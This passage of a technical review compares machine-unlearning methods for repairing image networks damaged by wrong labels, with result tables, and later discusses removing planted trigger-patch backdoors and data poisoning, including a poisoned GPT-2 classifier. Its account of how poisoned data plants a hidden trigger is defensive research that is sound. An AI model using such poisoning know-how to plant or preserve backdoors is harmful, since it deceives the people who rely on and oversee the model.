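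The two experiments also show that how well a score finds errors is a poor guide to how well it removes their effect. On CIFAR-100, the influence formula found errors at twice the rate of chance, but its edit lowered accuracy. Its edit on ImageNet recovered a quarter of the gap, even though the formula did no better than chance at finding errors there.

### From a ranking to an edit

The deletion test started from the exact list of wrong labels, so nobody has tested Diff-In on the full task of finding the errors and then deleting their effect. The detection results give some idea of how accurate Diff-In's own list would be. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports 7,473 problems in the GSM8K training set. At a 20% noise rate, about 1,495 have wrong answers and 5,978 have correct ones. The table applies Diff-In's self-influence results to these numbers.

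| Part of the ranking deleted | Problems deleted | Wrong answers left | Correct problems deleted | Wrong answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20% | 1,495 | 208 | 208 | 3.5% |
| First 30% | 2,242 | 117 | 864 | 2.2% |
| First 40% | 2,989 | 10 | 1,504 | 0.2% |

Deleting the first 20% would cut the error rate from 20% to 3.5% and lose 208 correct problems. Deleting the first 40% would remove nearly all the errors, but also a quarter of the correct problems. The 20% cut-off matches the noise rate that the researchers had chosen, whereas someone with a naturally noisy data set would have to guess the cut-off.

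The best cut-off may differ between retraining and editing. A longer list discards more correct examples in both cases, but for an edit it also makes the estimate worse, because Diff-In adds up the effect of removing each example as though the rest of the forget set were still in the data. An edit might therefore do better with a shorter list that misses some errors.

For a rough estimate, suppose the gain from an edit shrinks in proportion to the share of errors missing from the list, and deleting a few correct examples does no harm. On GSM8K, the edit would then recover about 67% of the gap instead of 77%, for an accuracy of 88.8%. On ImageNet, where the list would contain only 53.6% of the errors, it would recover about 32% instead of 60%.

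These estimates could be too high or too low. The errors that a ranking misses have low self-influence, so they may do less damage than the ones it finds. But they could also be errors that support one another, like the 100 identical emails in the spam example, and such errors can do a lot of damage together. The correct examples on the list tend to be unusual, so deleting them probably does more harm than deleting correct examples at random.

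Both steps can be tested together, as Li et al. (2026) did in *Delta-Influence* with poisoned images, which an attacker plants in the training data to make a model misbehave. Their method transforms the data and flags training images whose influence scores then fall sharply. They compared it with five other ways of finding the images and combined the resulting lists with five unlearning methods, on three kinds of attack and three data sets. They report that their lists led to the best unlearning in every setting. But poisoned images share a planted pattern, so this doesn't show that lists of random label errors would work as well.

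### Missing comparisons

Tan and colleagues compared Diff-In only with methods that need no retraining, because they considered this fairer. This excludes the most common unlearning methods, such as a few epochs of fine-tuning on the retain set or on randomly relabelled errors. The comparison with fine-tuning matters most to users, because anyone who has the list of errors usually has the clean data too. By the earlier count of gradients, a Diff-In edit on CIFAR-100 takes about as much computation as two epochs of training, so the natural test would be to compare it with two epochs of fine-tuning.

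That estimate of the edit's running time is a calculation, because the published timings cover only the scoring of image-caption pairs. It assumes that the code adds up the gradients of the forget set before computing the edit. Tan and colleagues instead describe the edit as a sum of separate estimates, one for each example. Computing it that way would take longer than 500 passes through CIFAR-100. Santana and Cordeiro trained their CIFAR networks for 200 epochs, so the edit would take longer than the retraining it is meant to avoid.

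An edit also needs the five checkpoints, which a developer must have saved during the original training. Tan and colleagues recommend using only the final checkpoint when time is short, but they tested that version for choosing training data, not for deletion.

All four deletion tests used uniformly random errors at a rate of 20%. Random errors are the easiest kind for self-influence to find, because they have little in common. Summing single-example effects should also be more accurate for random errors than for errors that all push the weights in the same direction, such as when a labeller habitually calls one breed of dog by another's name. Santana and Cordeiro's comparison of other unlearning methods covers symmetric noise at up to 80%, asymmetric, instance-dependent and open-set noise, and the naturally noisy Food-101N. Diff-In has no published results at these higher rates or on the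 other kinds of noise.

Test accuracy was also the only outcome measured, so the results don't show whether the edited networks still gave the wrong labels to the mislabelled training images, or whether their predictions resembled those of the retrained networks. An edit could raise accuracy without removing the effect of the wrong labels, for instance by making an overfitted network's predictions less extreme. A useful control would be an edit of the same size computed from randomly chosen, correctly labelled examples, which should not raise accuracy if the gains come from removing that effect.

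As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of the deletion results. A replication matters more than usual here because the formula printed in the paper moves the weights the wrong way in the five-number example, so a reader can't rebuild the method from the paper alone.

The closest outside evidence concerns related estimators. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the faster version of Hara and colleagues' recursion that uses data value embeddings. They removed one example from one training step, continued the run, and compared the actual change in validation loss with the estimated one. Their models trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, while the estimator assumed plain SGD. For Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned to follow instructions, the rank correlation was between 0.16 and 0.33, depending on the learning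 rate. A new version of the estimator that follows AdamW's updates raised the correlation to between 0.28 and 0.67. Diff-In lies between these two estimators because it accounts for only part of Adam's updates.

On a small network trained on MNIST, Deng and colleagues traced most of the remaining error to the estimated change in the weights, which is what an edit uses. The error grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the example. If the same holds for Diff-In, its edits should work best after short fine-tuning with a low learning rate, and worst for networks trained from scratch. Tan and colleagues' results only partly fit this prediction. The edit recovered more of the gap on GSM8K than on ImageNet or Tiny-ImageNet, but it recovered the largest share on CIFAR-100, where the network was trained from scratch.

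Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts the size of the error in each example's estimate, using only the original training run. Its rank correlation with the actual errors was between 0.83 and 0.89. A similar formula for Diff-In could predict before an edit which wrong labels Diff-In is likely to remove badly, and a user could handle those examples with a method that trains on the clean data instead.

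## Other unlearning methods on mislabelled images

In August 2026, Santana and Cordeiro compared fine-tuning on the clean data with four other unlearning methods, none of which needs influence scores or a curvature matrix. They tested the methods on wrongly labelled data, whereas most unlearning research deletes correctly labelled data.

### Five update rules

All five methods start from the trained weights and take ordinary training steps on changed data or with changed gradients. Let $S$ be the forget set, $R$ the retain set, $\eta$ the learning rate and $B$ a batch of images.

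Gradient ascent, which Santana and Cordeiro call NegGrad, draws its batches from $S$ and raises their loss:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\eta}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B\subset S}\nabla\ell_i(\theta).$$

Fine-tuning draws its batches from $R$ and lowers their loss:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B\subset R}\nabla\ell_i(\theta).$$

Fine-tuning on $R$ never uses the bad examples and relies on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from data it no longer trains on. If training had reached an exact minimum, the first step on all of $R$ would point the same way as a step of ascent on $S$, because the two sets' summed gradients cancel. Unlike ascent, though, fine-tuning has a stopping point. In the five-number example, ten steps of size 0.25 on the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 take the fitted value from 6 to 2.70, close to the right answer of 2.5.

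Fine-tuning is warm-start retraining that stops early, and it is slow in directions where the loss is nearly flat. With a curvature of 0.01 instead of 1, the same ten steps would cover only about 2.5% of the distance. It can also fail completely. In the earlier example with two weights, the network fitted the remaining example exactly, so fine-tuning would have no gradient to follow and would leave the error in place.

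Random relabelling gives each image in $S$ a new label, drawn uniformly from all the classes, and then trains on $R$ and the relabelled images. This pushes against a memorised label much harder than ascent does. If a network assigns probability 0.99 to "truck" for a cat mislabelled as a truck, then with the usual classification loss, ascent pushes the truck score down with a strength of $1-0.99=0.01$, while training on a new label such as "frog" pushes it down with a strength of 0.99. As the truck probability falls, ascent pushes harder and relabelling pushes less, so relabelling is more stable.

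Random relabelling also adds new errors, since a random label is correct only one time in ten on CIFAR-10 and one time in a hundred on CIFAR-100. The method works only if a few epochs are enough to remove the association between an image and its old label but too few for the model to memorise the new label.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, restricted the update to the weights that matter most for the forget set. Their method computes the gradient of the forget set's loss at the trained weights $\hat\theta$ and marks each weight $j$ whose entry is at least a threshold $\gamma$ in size:

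$$m_j=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\bigl|\partial L_S(\hat\theta)/\partial\theta_j\bigr|\ge\gamma\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An unlearning method, usually random relabelling, then changes only the weights with $m_j=1$. Santana and Cordeiro describe the update as gradient ascent on the marked weights and gradient descent on the others, but they also group SalUn with the relabelling methods. In all eight of their CIFAR-10 tests with ordinary wrong labels, the accuracy of SalUn was within 0.2 points of that of relabelling, which suggests that their code uses relabelling.

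Wu and Harandi (2024), in *MUNBa*, treated unlearning as a negotiation between two players, one that wants to forget and one that wants to preserve accuracy. Each proposes a gradient, $g_F$ or $g_R$, and a step against the direction $d$ gives the players gains of $g_F^\top d$ and $g_R^\top d$. Nash's solution to a bargaining problem maximises the product of the gains. For steps of a fixed length, the best direction is

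$$d\;\propto\;\frac{g_R}{\|g_R\|}+\frac{g_F}{\|g_F\|}.$$

Suppose $g_R=(1,0)$ and $g_F=(-6,8)$. Their sum is $(-5,8)$, and a step against it raises the loss on the retained data because $g_F$ is ten times as long as $g_R$. The bargaining direction is $(0.4,0.8)$, and a small step against it improves both retention and forgetting. The supplement to the published *MUNBa* paper (2025) proves that such a direction exists whenever the two gradients conflict without being exactly opposite.

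### Results with wrong labels

Santana and Cordeiro trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs on noisy versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then ran each method for 10 epochs. They repeated everything with three random seeds. The forget set contained exactly the errors they had introduced. They used a learning rate of 0.013 for every method except ascent, for which they used 0.0001 to prevent divergence. They did not retune the settings for different kinds of noise.

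The table gives test accuracy for the three methods that train on the retain set without bargaining.

| Noise | CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, relabelling | CIFAR-10, SalUn | CIFAR-100, fine-tuning | CIFAR-100, relabelling | CIFAR-100, SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric 20% | 92.05% | 92.33% | 92.41% | 67.02% | 68.32% | 68.08% |
| Symmetric 50% | 87.93% | 88.97% | 88.96% | 61.64% | 62.57% | 62.25% |
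| Symmetric 80% | 76.79% | 76.07% | 76.19% | 36.48% | 32.09% | 30.70% |
| Asymmetric 40% | 92.79% | 92.39% | 92.58% | – | – | – |
| Instance-dependent 20% | 91.84% | 92.28% | 92.44% | 65.46% | 67.55% | 67.79% |
| Instance-dependent 30% | 91.07% | 91.64% | 91.52% | 61.43% | 65.08% | 64.70% |
| Instance-dependent 40% | 91.71% | 91.99% | 92.16% | 62.29% | 64.72% | 64.95% |
| Instance-dependent 50% | 88.11% | 89.28% | 89.26% | 62.62% | 63.92% | 63.37% |

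Under asymmetric noise, the noisy network scored 89.36% and clean retraining scored 93.27%. Fine-tuning recovered 0.88 of that gap, SalUn 0.82, relabelling 0.77 and MUNBa 0.72. Gradient ascent scored 89.53%, recovering 0.04 of the gap. It hardly changed the network because its learning rate was 130 times smaller than the others' and its gradient is tiny on memorised labels.

With 40% instance-dependent label noise on CIFAR-10, relabelling and SalUn scored slightly above clean retraining, at 91.76%. The retrained networks' scores had a standard deviation of 2.53 points across seeds, so this doesn't show that the two methods were better than retraining.

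Falcao and Cordeiro (2025), in *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning*, deleted a random half of the correctly labelled images and retrained on the rest, reaching 91.76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 67.37% on CIFAR-100. These figures give a rough upper limit for unlearning under 50% symmetric noise, because clean retraining there also uses a correctly labelled random half of the images. If the training set-ups are similar, relabelling fell about 2.8 points short of this limit on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on CIFAR-100.

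Relabelling had its clearest advantage over fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 with instance-dependent noise, where it led by 1.3 to 3.7 points. Santana and Cordeiro argue that such errors are systematic and become part of the features the network learns, so the network must be actively pushed away from them. The evidence is noisy, however, as fine-tuning did slightly better at 50% label noise than at 30%, and its standard deviations reached 3 points.

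At 80% symmetric noise, the ranking reversed. Four in five images were in the forget set, so relabelling trained the model mostly on random labels, and on CIFAR-100 it scored 4.4 points below fine-tuning. MUNBa did best on CIFAR-10, with 79.73%. On CIFAR-100, the difference between MUNBa and fine-tuning was within one standard deviation.

SalUn's mask made no reliable difference. Relabelling without it was as accurate and usually took about two thirds of the time.

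Santana and Cordeiro also ran fine-tuning, SalUn and MUNBa in the symmetric-noise tests with 25% to 100% of the wrong labels identified. Accuracy rose steadily with the share identified, and partial lists still gave large gains. They did not test lists that also included correctly labelled images.

### Food-101N and the saving in time

The label errors in Food-101N occurred naturally, and the forget set came from the images identified as noisy in the supplied data. The networks trained for 100 epochs, and the repairs again took 10 epochs. Santana and Cordeiro ran each method only once.

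| Method | Test accuracy | Minutes | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy network | 71.30% | 703 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 71.19% | 9 | −0.04 |
| MUNBa | 72.75% | 91 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuning | 72.84% | 36 | 0.53 |
| SalUn | 72.86% | 45 | 0.54 |
| Random relabelling | 73.10% | 41 | 0.62 |
| Clean retraining | 74.19% | 422 | 1 |

The best four methods are within 0.35 points of one another. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation between seeds was often that large, so one run isn't enough to rank them. The gap of about 1.5 points between these methods and the noisy network is more convincing.

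Relabelling took about a tenth of the time of retraining because it ran for 10 epochs instead of 100. On CIFAR-100 with 50% instance-dependent noise, relabelling took 1.15 minutes and retraining 15.10, a factor of 13, although Santana and Cordeiro describe the saving in such cases as roughly twentyfold. They don't compare against a network trained from scratch on the clean data for only 10 or 20 epochs, with a learning rate schedule to match, so their results don't show how much a repair gains from starting with weights trained on the noisy labels.

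### When retraining is worse than doing nothing

In the open-set tests, pictures from CIFAR-100 carried random CIFAR-10 labels. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Wrong labels / outside pictures | Noisy network | Clean retraining | Fine-tuning | Relabelling | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 30% | 95.11% | 93.77% | 93.31% | 90.46% | 91.86% |
| 0% / 60% | 95.11% | 90.98% | 93.16% | 88.37% | 90.57% |
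| 30% / 30% | 89.34% | 75.64% | 81.45% | 89.20% | 89.32% |

Clean retraining scored lower than the noisy network in all three settings. With outside pictures alone, gradient ascent was the best repair, scoring 95.03% in the 30% setting because it changed the network least. Relabelling did worst there because an outside picture belongs to none of the ten classes, so a new random label is as wrong as the old one.

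Santana and Cordeiro attribute the lower accuracy of clean retraining to both the loss of useful features from the outside pictures and the smaller training set. Where the outside pictures were the only noise, the smaller set alone may explain the drop. The noisy network scored 95.11% with both 30% and 60% outside pictures, which they say is close to the accuracy of a network trained on clean CIFAR-10. They write in one place that the outside pictures replaced CIFAR-10 images, and in another that they were inserted while every CIFAR-10 image kept its correct label. If the noisy networks were trained on all 50,000 genuine images, clean retraining scored lower because it used only 70% or 40% of them.

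Other results from the same laboratory fit this reading. Falcao and Cordeiro measured scores of 94.44% after retraining on 90% of CIFAR-10 and 91.76% after retraining on half of it. The open-set retraining scores, 93.77% on 70% and 90.98% on 40%, follow the same smooth decline, so the outside pictures may have done little harm or good.

The last row has a different problem. Clean retraining scored 15 points lower than in the row above, although both runs should have used 20,000 correctly labelled images. Fine-tuning took 0.50 minutes in each case, which suggests that the retain sets were the same size. A smaller data set therefore can't explain the lower score, and some wrong labels may have remained in the retain set.

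Even so, the result shows why retraining is a poor target for some repairs. A repair, unlike a deletion for privacy, is meant to improve the model, and at 60% outside pictures, matching retraining exactly would have lowered accuracy by 4.13 points. A developer should first check on trustworthy held-out data whether removing the suspect examples helps. One way is to train a smaller model with and without them, although it may respond differently to noise.

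### SAP and repair without a list of errors

The five methods above all need to know which labels are wrong. Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025), in *SAP*, developed a repair that does not. SAP stands for Scaled Activation Projection. It looks for the patterns of activity that correctly labelled images produce inside the network and weakens the response to everything else. It changes the weights once, in these steps:

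1. Compute the noisy network's loss on every training image and keep the 1,000 images with the lowest loss, which are the most likely to be labelled correctly.
2. Run these images through the network and collect the inputs to each layer in a matrix. For a convolutional layer, which slides a small filter over the image, each patch under the filter counts as one input.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions $u_1,u_2,\dots$ and the share $\tilde\sigma_i$ of the inputs' total squared size along each one.
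4. Give each direction an importance between 0 and 1,
$$\lambda_i=\frac{\alpha\tilde\sigma_i}{(\alpha-1)\tilde\sigma_i+1}.$$
5. Replace the layer's weight matrix $W$ with $W\,U\Lambda U^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are the directions $u_i$ and $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of their importances.

The scale $\alpha$ sets how weak a direction must be before SAP suppresses it. Kodge and colleagues found that 30,000 worked well across data sets, networks and noise rates. At that value, a direction with 1% of the total keeps 99.7% of its strength, one with 1/30,000 of the total keeps half, and one with a millionth keeps 3%. The reasoning is that a network needs unusual internal activity to fit wrong labels, and clean images rarely produce that activity.

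SAP uses the labels only to choose the 1,000 images. The later steps depend only on the network's activity, so a wrong label among the chosen images does no direct harm. Running the same procedure on 1,000 random training images would show whether SAP's gain comes from picking clean data or from suppressing rare directions in general.

Kodge and colleagues compared SAP with SSD, SCRUB and fine-tuning on a ResNet-18. SSD shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the rest of the data. SCRUB alternates between pushing the network's outputs away from the original network's on the forget set and keeping them close on the retain set. Fine-tuning ran for 50 epochs on 5,000 correctly labelled images. The table shows test accuracy with 25% noise and, in brackets, the share of the gap recovered. Hierarchical noise mixes up related classes, such as cats and dogs.

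| Method | CIFAR-10, symmetric | CIFAR-10, hierarchical | CIFAR-100, symmetric | CIFAR-100, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy network | 79.47% | 86.42% | 54.75% | 57.82% |
| SSD | 79.48% (0.00) | 86.39% (0.00) | 54.77% (0.00) | 57.83% (0.00) |
| SCRUB | 83.77% (0.33) | 88.00% (0.24) | 57.36% (0.16) | 60.24% (0.18) |
| Fine-tuning | 85.16% (0.44) | 88.23% (0.27) | 57.33% (0.16) | 59.98% (0.16) |
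| SAP | 85.49% (0.46) | 87.92% (0.22) | 58.74% (0.25) | 60.76% (0.22) |
| Clean retraining | 92.45% | 93.14% | 71.00% | 71.16% |

SAP did best in three of the four columns without any list, but it recovered less than half of the lost accuracy everywhere. It also did relatively poorly on CIFAR-10 when the errors swapped similar classes. Images of cats and dogs probably produce very similar internal activity, so a projection can't easily remove the confusion between them.

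The other methods would probably have done better with more data. Santana and Cordeiro's fine-tuning used every correctly labelled image, 40,000 of them at 20% noise, and reached 92.05% on CIFAR-10. An extended version of the SAP paper, *SAP* (2024), gives SCRUB 5,000 retained and 1,000 mislabelled images instead of 1,000 and 200. This raised SCRUB's average on CIFAR-10 to 87.65%, about the same as SAP's 87.66%, and SCRUB beat SAP by 0.71 points on CIFAR-100. But tuning SCRUB required searching 675 combinations of settings, compared with 16 for SAP. Kodge and colleagues chose the settings on held-out data with the same label noise, so a user would not need a clean validation set.

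The extended version also reports that fine-tuning on low-loss images, instead of images known to be correctly labelled, severely reduced accuracy. Low loss is therefore good enough for choosing SAP's 1,000 images but not for choosing a training set.

SAP gave smaller gains on networks trained with methods designed to resist noise. One such method, MentorMix, reached 89.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 25% symmetric noise, about four points higher than ordinary training followed by SAP. Applying SAP after MentorMix added another 0.87 points. A developer who still controls the training run may therefore gain more from changing it than from repairing the model afterwards. *Revisiting Learning with Noisy Labels* proposes combining the two by building unlearning into training on noisy labels.

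On Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs with natural label errors, SAP raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 67.48% to 69.64% and that of a vision transformer from 69.12% to 71.43%. It raised accuracy by 0.92 points on Mini-WebVision, which also has natural label errors. These tests did not include retraining on clean data, so it is unknown how much of the gap to a cleanly retrained model SAP closed.

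### What each method needs

Even the most accurate method may be unusable if the developer didn't save what it needs. The table compares the methods in this section with the influence-based edits described earlier. All of them need the final weights.

| Method | List of wrong labels | Other training data | Earlier checkpoints | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence formula | Yes | All of it, to estimate the Hessian | No | Inverse Hessian times one vector |
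| SSSE | Yes | All of it once, to build the matrix | No | Stored inverse of the empirical Fisher matrix, in blocks |
| Diff-In | Yes | One random batch per checkpoint | About five | Hessian-vector products only |
| Gradient ascent | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fine-tuning | Only to exclude them | Retain set | No | No |
| Random relabelling | Yes | Retain set | No | No |
| SalUn | Yes | Retain set | No | No, but one gradient to build the mask |
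| MUNBa | Yes | Retain set | No | No |
| SAP | No | 1,000 low-loss images | No | No, but a decomposition for each layer |

If the original training data are gone and only the bad examples remain, gradient ascent is the simplest option that works in principle, but its results here were poor. SSSE can also work in that case if the developer stored the inverse matrix. Diff-In suits a developer who kept checkpoints and wants to avoid more training. If the developer has the full data set and a good list of the bad examples, relabelling or fine-tuning needs the least preparation.

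### Why the results can't be ranked against Diff-In's

Tan and colleagues used Diff-In's edit to raise a CIFAR-100 network's accuracy from 70.7% to 73.6% under 20% symmetric label noise. Relabelling brought Santana and Cordeiro's network to 68.32% under nominally the same noise, but Tan and colleagues' network scored higher than that even before the edit.

This network was also only 3.4 points below clean retraining, whereas the one Kodge and colleagues trained with 25% noise was 16 points below. Clean retraining reached similar accuracy in both studies (74.1% and 71.0%), so the noisy networks must have memorised very different amounts. The length of training, the strength of weight decay and the data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as flips) could all cause this difference.

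Comparing shares of the gap does not solve the problem. Diff-In recovered 0.85 of its gap and SAP only 0.25, but SAP gained more accuracy (4.0 points, against 2.9 for Diff-In). The last points before full recovery may be harder to gain than the first, or a lightly damaged network may be easier to repair. Neither study can distinguish between these possibilities.

A fair test would give every method the same noisy starting weights, planted errors and list, and would save checkpoints during training for Diff-In to use. It would also use the same augmentation for all methods, because Falcao and Cordeiro found that changing augmentation alone reduced the average gap between unlearned and retrained networks by up to 40.12%.

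Each method would also need the same number of tuning trials. Fan, Liu and colleagues found that an edit based on influence functions gave very different results on CIFAR-10 depending on how strongly they regularised the Fisher matrix. They also found that results from deleting 10% of the data did not hold when they deleted 50%, so the test should include several noise rates. Santana and Cordeiro took their fixed settings from SalUn's evaluation protocol for ordinary deletion, and these may not suit all five methods equally well on label noise.

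Computation matters as much as accuracy when comparing these methods. By the earlier estimate, a Diff-In edit on CIFAR-100 takes about as many gradients as two epochs of training, whereas the five methods had ten epochs. A useful test would compare accuracy at two, five and ten epochs' worth of computation, with a short training run from scratch on the clean data as a baseline. *MUBox* (2025) provides a framework for comparing unlearning methods under the same conditions, which could make this test easier to set up.

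## When only some of the corrupted examples are known

Most of the repairs described so far started from a complete list of the errors, which a developer who discovers a problem after training rarely has. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) defined corrective unlearning as removing the harmful effect of corrupted data from a trained model when only part of that data is known. Suppose 500 of 50,000 training images are bad, and an inspector checks a random tenth of the images and finds 50 of the bad ones. The forget set then holds those 50, and the other 450 bad images remain in the retain set.

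For a privacy request, the right target is retraining without the forget set, because that set contains all the data to remove. Here, that retraining would still include the 450 remaining errors and may bring the damage back. The target is therefore clean retraining, without any of the errors, which the developer can't do without the full list. Goel and colleagues judge a repair by two accuracies, both measured on new data with correct labels. Corrected accuracy is for the kind of input that the corruption affects, and retain accuracy is for everything else.

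The known examples are assumed to be a random sample of the corrupted ones, as they would be after a random inspection. A developer could try to use the sample to find the rest, but results from learning theory suggest that this can be impossible when the sample is small and the corruption is subtle.

### Trigger patterns and swapped labels

Goel and colleagues tested two kinds of corruption. In the trigger test, some training images had the same small white patch in one corner and were labeled class zero, whatever they showed. A network trained on such data puts any new image with the patch in class zero and classifies other images normally. In the swap test, half the images in each of two similar classes had the other class's label. The pairs were cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, and maples and oaks in CIFAR-100. The corrupted images made up 1% of the training data, except in the cat and dog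 test, which needed 10% to show a clear effect.

Retraining without the identified images removed the trigger effect only when nearly all the trigger images had been found. It brought no improvement when fewer than 80% were found, and even 80% was not enough to remove the effect. Deleting 400 of the 500 trigger images leaves 100, or 0.2% of the training set. A separate test that started with only 100 trigger images followed the same pattern, so 100 are enough to cause the effect.

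With swapped labels, corrected accuracy after retraining rose steadily as the list grew, much as Santana and Cordeiro found for symmetric noise. Swapped labels and trigger images differ in the labels that remain after deletion. When half the cats are labelled "dog", deleting 80% of the wrong labels leaves about 17% of the remaining cats mislabelled, and the correctly labelled majority outweighs them. Deleting 80% of the trigger images leaves 100 images with the patch, all still labelled class zero, and no clean image contradicts the rule that the patch means class zero.

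Fine-tuning and SCRUB also train on the retain set, and they did poorly on the trigger for the same reason. SCRUB did well in a medical test with only two classes, tumour tissue or none, because pushing the network away from the wrong label pushes it towards the right one.

### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) was the exception. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, designed it to delete data without any further training. For each weight $j$, it computes an importance $F_j$, the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight over the training data. It then computes the same average over the forget set, $F^S_j$, and changes the weights as follows:

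$$\theta_j\leftarrow\begin{cases}\min\!\left(\dfrac{\lambda F_j}{F^S_j},\,1\right)\theta_j&\text{if }F^S_j>\alpha F_j\\[2mm]\theta_j&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

SSD shrinks a weight only if the ratio of its importance to the forget set to its importance to the data in general exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how strongly SSD shrinks it. With $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=1$, a weight with a ratio of 800 falls almost to zero, one with a ratio of 20 keeps 5% of its value, and one with a ratio of 5 doesn't change. A developer can compute the importances $F_j$ once after training and then discard the training data.

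SSD can only shrink weights, whereas an influence-based edit estimates where retraining would put them. In the five-number example, if the bad value had been $-20$ instead of 20, training would have given $-2$, and shrinking can't turn $-2$ into the 2.5 that retraining would give. The method therefore suits damage in weights that matter little for the clean data.

The trigger seems to cause this kind of damage. SSD restored corrected accuracy with only 50 of the 500 trigger images (10%) identified. All 500 depend on the same link between the patch and class zero, so weakening that link repairs the model's response to all of them.

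On swapped labels, SSD never beat the unrepaired network, even with the full list of corrupted examples. Goel and colleagues suspected that the confusion between two classes is spread over many weights, and plotted the importance ratios to check. In the trigger test a few weights had ratios as high as about 800, whereas in the swap test no ratio reached 200. The weights that make the network confuse cats with dogs are presumably also the ones it uses to recognise them, so shrinking those weights can't remove the confusion without harming recognition. This fits Kodge and colleagues' tests, in which SSD recovered none of the accuracy lost to label noise.

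Using SSD to undo the trigger's effect also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, by an average of 8.94 points from 90.52% on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 points from 73.79% on CIFAR-100. Retraining and fine-tuning both raised it slightly. SSD took 1.8 minutes, against 49.9 for retraining, but that excludes the search for good settings. Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations of SSD's two settings in each case and kept the best, and the outcome depended heavily on the choice.

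Choosing the settings is hard because a developer may not have correct labels for the affected inputs. Goel and colleagues scored settings by the average of validation accuracy and the share of the forget set whose predicted class changed. This score doesn't need correct labels for the forget set, but it counts a change from one wrong class to another the same as a correction.

### Unlearning without the forget set

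In April 2026, Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, reported success with 10% of the corrupted data identified, using a method called RELOAD. They built it for privacy requests, so that a company could delete a person's data at once and unlearn it later. The company saves one thing from training, the summed gradient over all the data at the end. Subtracting the summed gradient of the retain set gives the gradient of the deleted data:

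$$\nabla L_{\text{forget}}=\nabla L_{\text{all}}-\nabla L_{\text{retain}}.$$

RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent along this difference. It then reinitializes the weights for which the forget set's gradient is small compared with the gradient of all the data, and fine-tunes the network on the retain set. The reasoning is that a weight with a small gradient already fits the forget set well. SalUn and SSD instead change the weights where the forget set's gradient is large.

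On CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, RELOAD kept corrected accuracy high when 10% or more of those images were identified, while the other methods often struggled when few were. On poisoned CIFAR-100 data, a method that trains the network towards random outputs on the forget set did better than RELOAD but took much more computation.

RELOAD's success is surprising because, with 10 of 100 corrupted images identified, the fine-tuning data still contain the other 90. Goel and colleagues found that retraining on such data brings the trigger back. RELOAD may avoid this because fine-tuning starts from mostly intact weights and ends before the network relearns the pattern. If so, the result depends on how long the fine-tuning runs, and longer runs should be checked before anyone relies on it.

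### When the list is complete and repair still fails

Removing the effect of corrupted examples can be difficult even when all of them are known. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight unlearning methods every corrupted example and allowed each method up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. They tested the methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. In the main tests, 1.5% of the training data was corrupted.

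One kind of corruption was meant to lower overall accuracy, so test accuracy directly measures how well a repair worked. The table shows the results after ten epochs. For the two methods that raised accuracy, the share of the gap recovered is in brackets.

| CIFAR-10 network | 750 corrupted images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 87.71% (0.80) | 87.57% (0.86) | 86.69% (0.87) |
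| SCRUB | 85.48% (0.50) | 85.45% (0.69) | 84.15% (0.74) |
| Fine-tuning the last layers only | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
| Retraining the last layers only | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Retraining on clean data | 89.24% | 89.24% | 89.24% |

Fine-tuning repaired most of the damage, while gradient ascent reduced the network to guessing. SCRUB recovered at least half of the gap by Pawelczyk and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it fails completely on this kind of corruption.

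The retraining figure rises from 87.04% after two epochs to 89.24% after ten, which suggests that the retrained networks were trained for the same small number of epochs as the repaired ones. If so, training from scratch on the clean data beat every unlearning method at every number of epochs tested, and starting from the damaged weights brought no advantage. Santana and Cordeiro's tests did not include this comparison.

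Other kinds of corruption were harder to remove. Some made a network misclassify particular inputs while its general accuracy stayed normal. Fine-tuning kept test accuracy competitive but typically left those errors in place. Gradient ascent reduced them in the image network but not in GPT-2, and no method matched retraining on both accuracy and removing the effects of the corruption.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also added random noise to some training images. The noise has no noticeable effect on accuracy, but it leaves a measurable trace in the network. For each noisy image, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the clean version and compare its direction with that of the noise. The resulting score averages zero if the network kept no trace. In one test, the size of the average was 0.346 before unlearning and 0.234 after unlearning by fine-tuning with added noise, so about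 two thirds of the trace remained. This is a failure for a privacy request, but it matters less for a repair because a trace of harmless noise does no damage.

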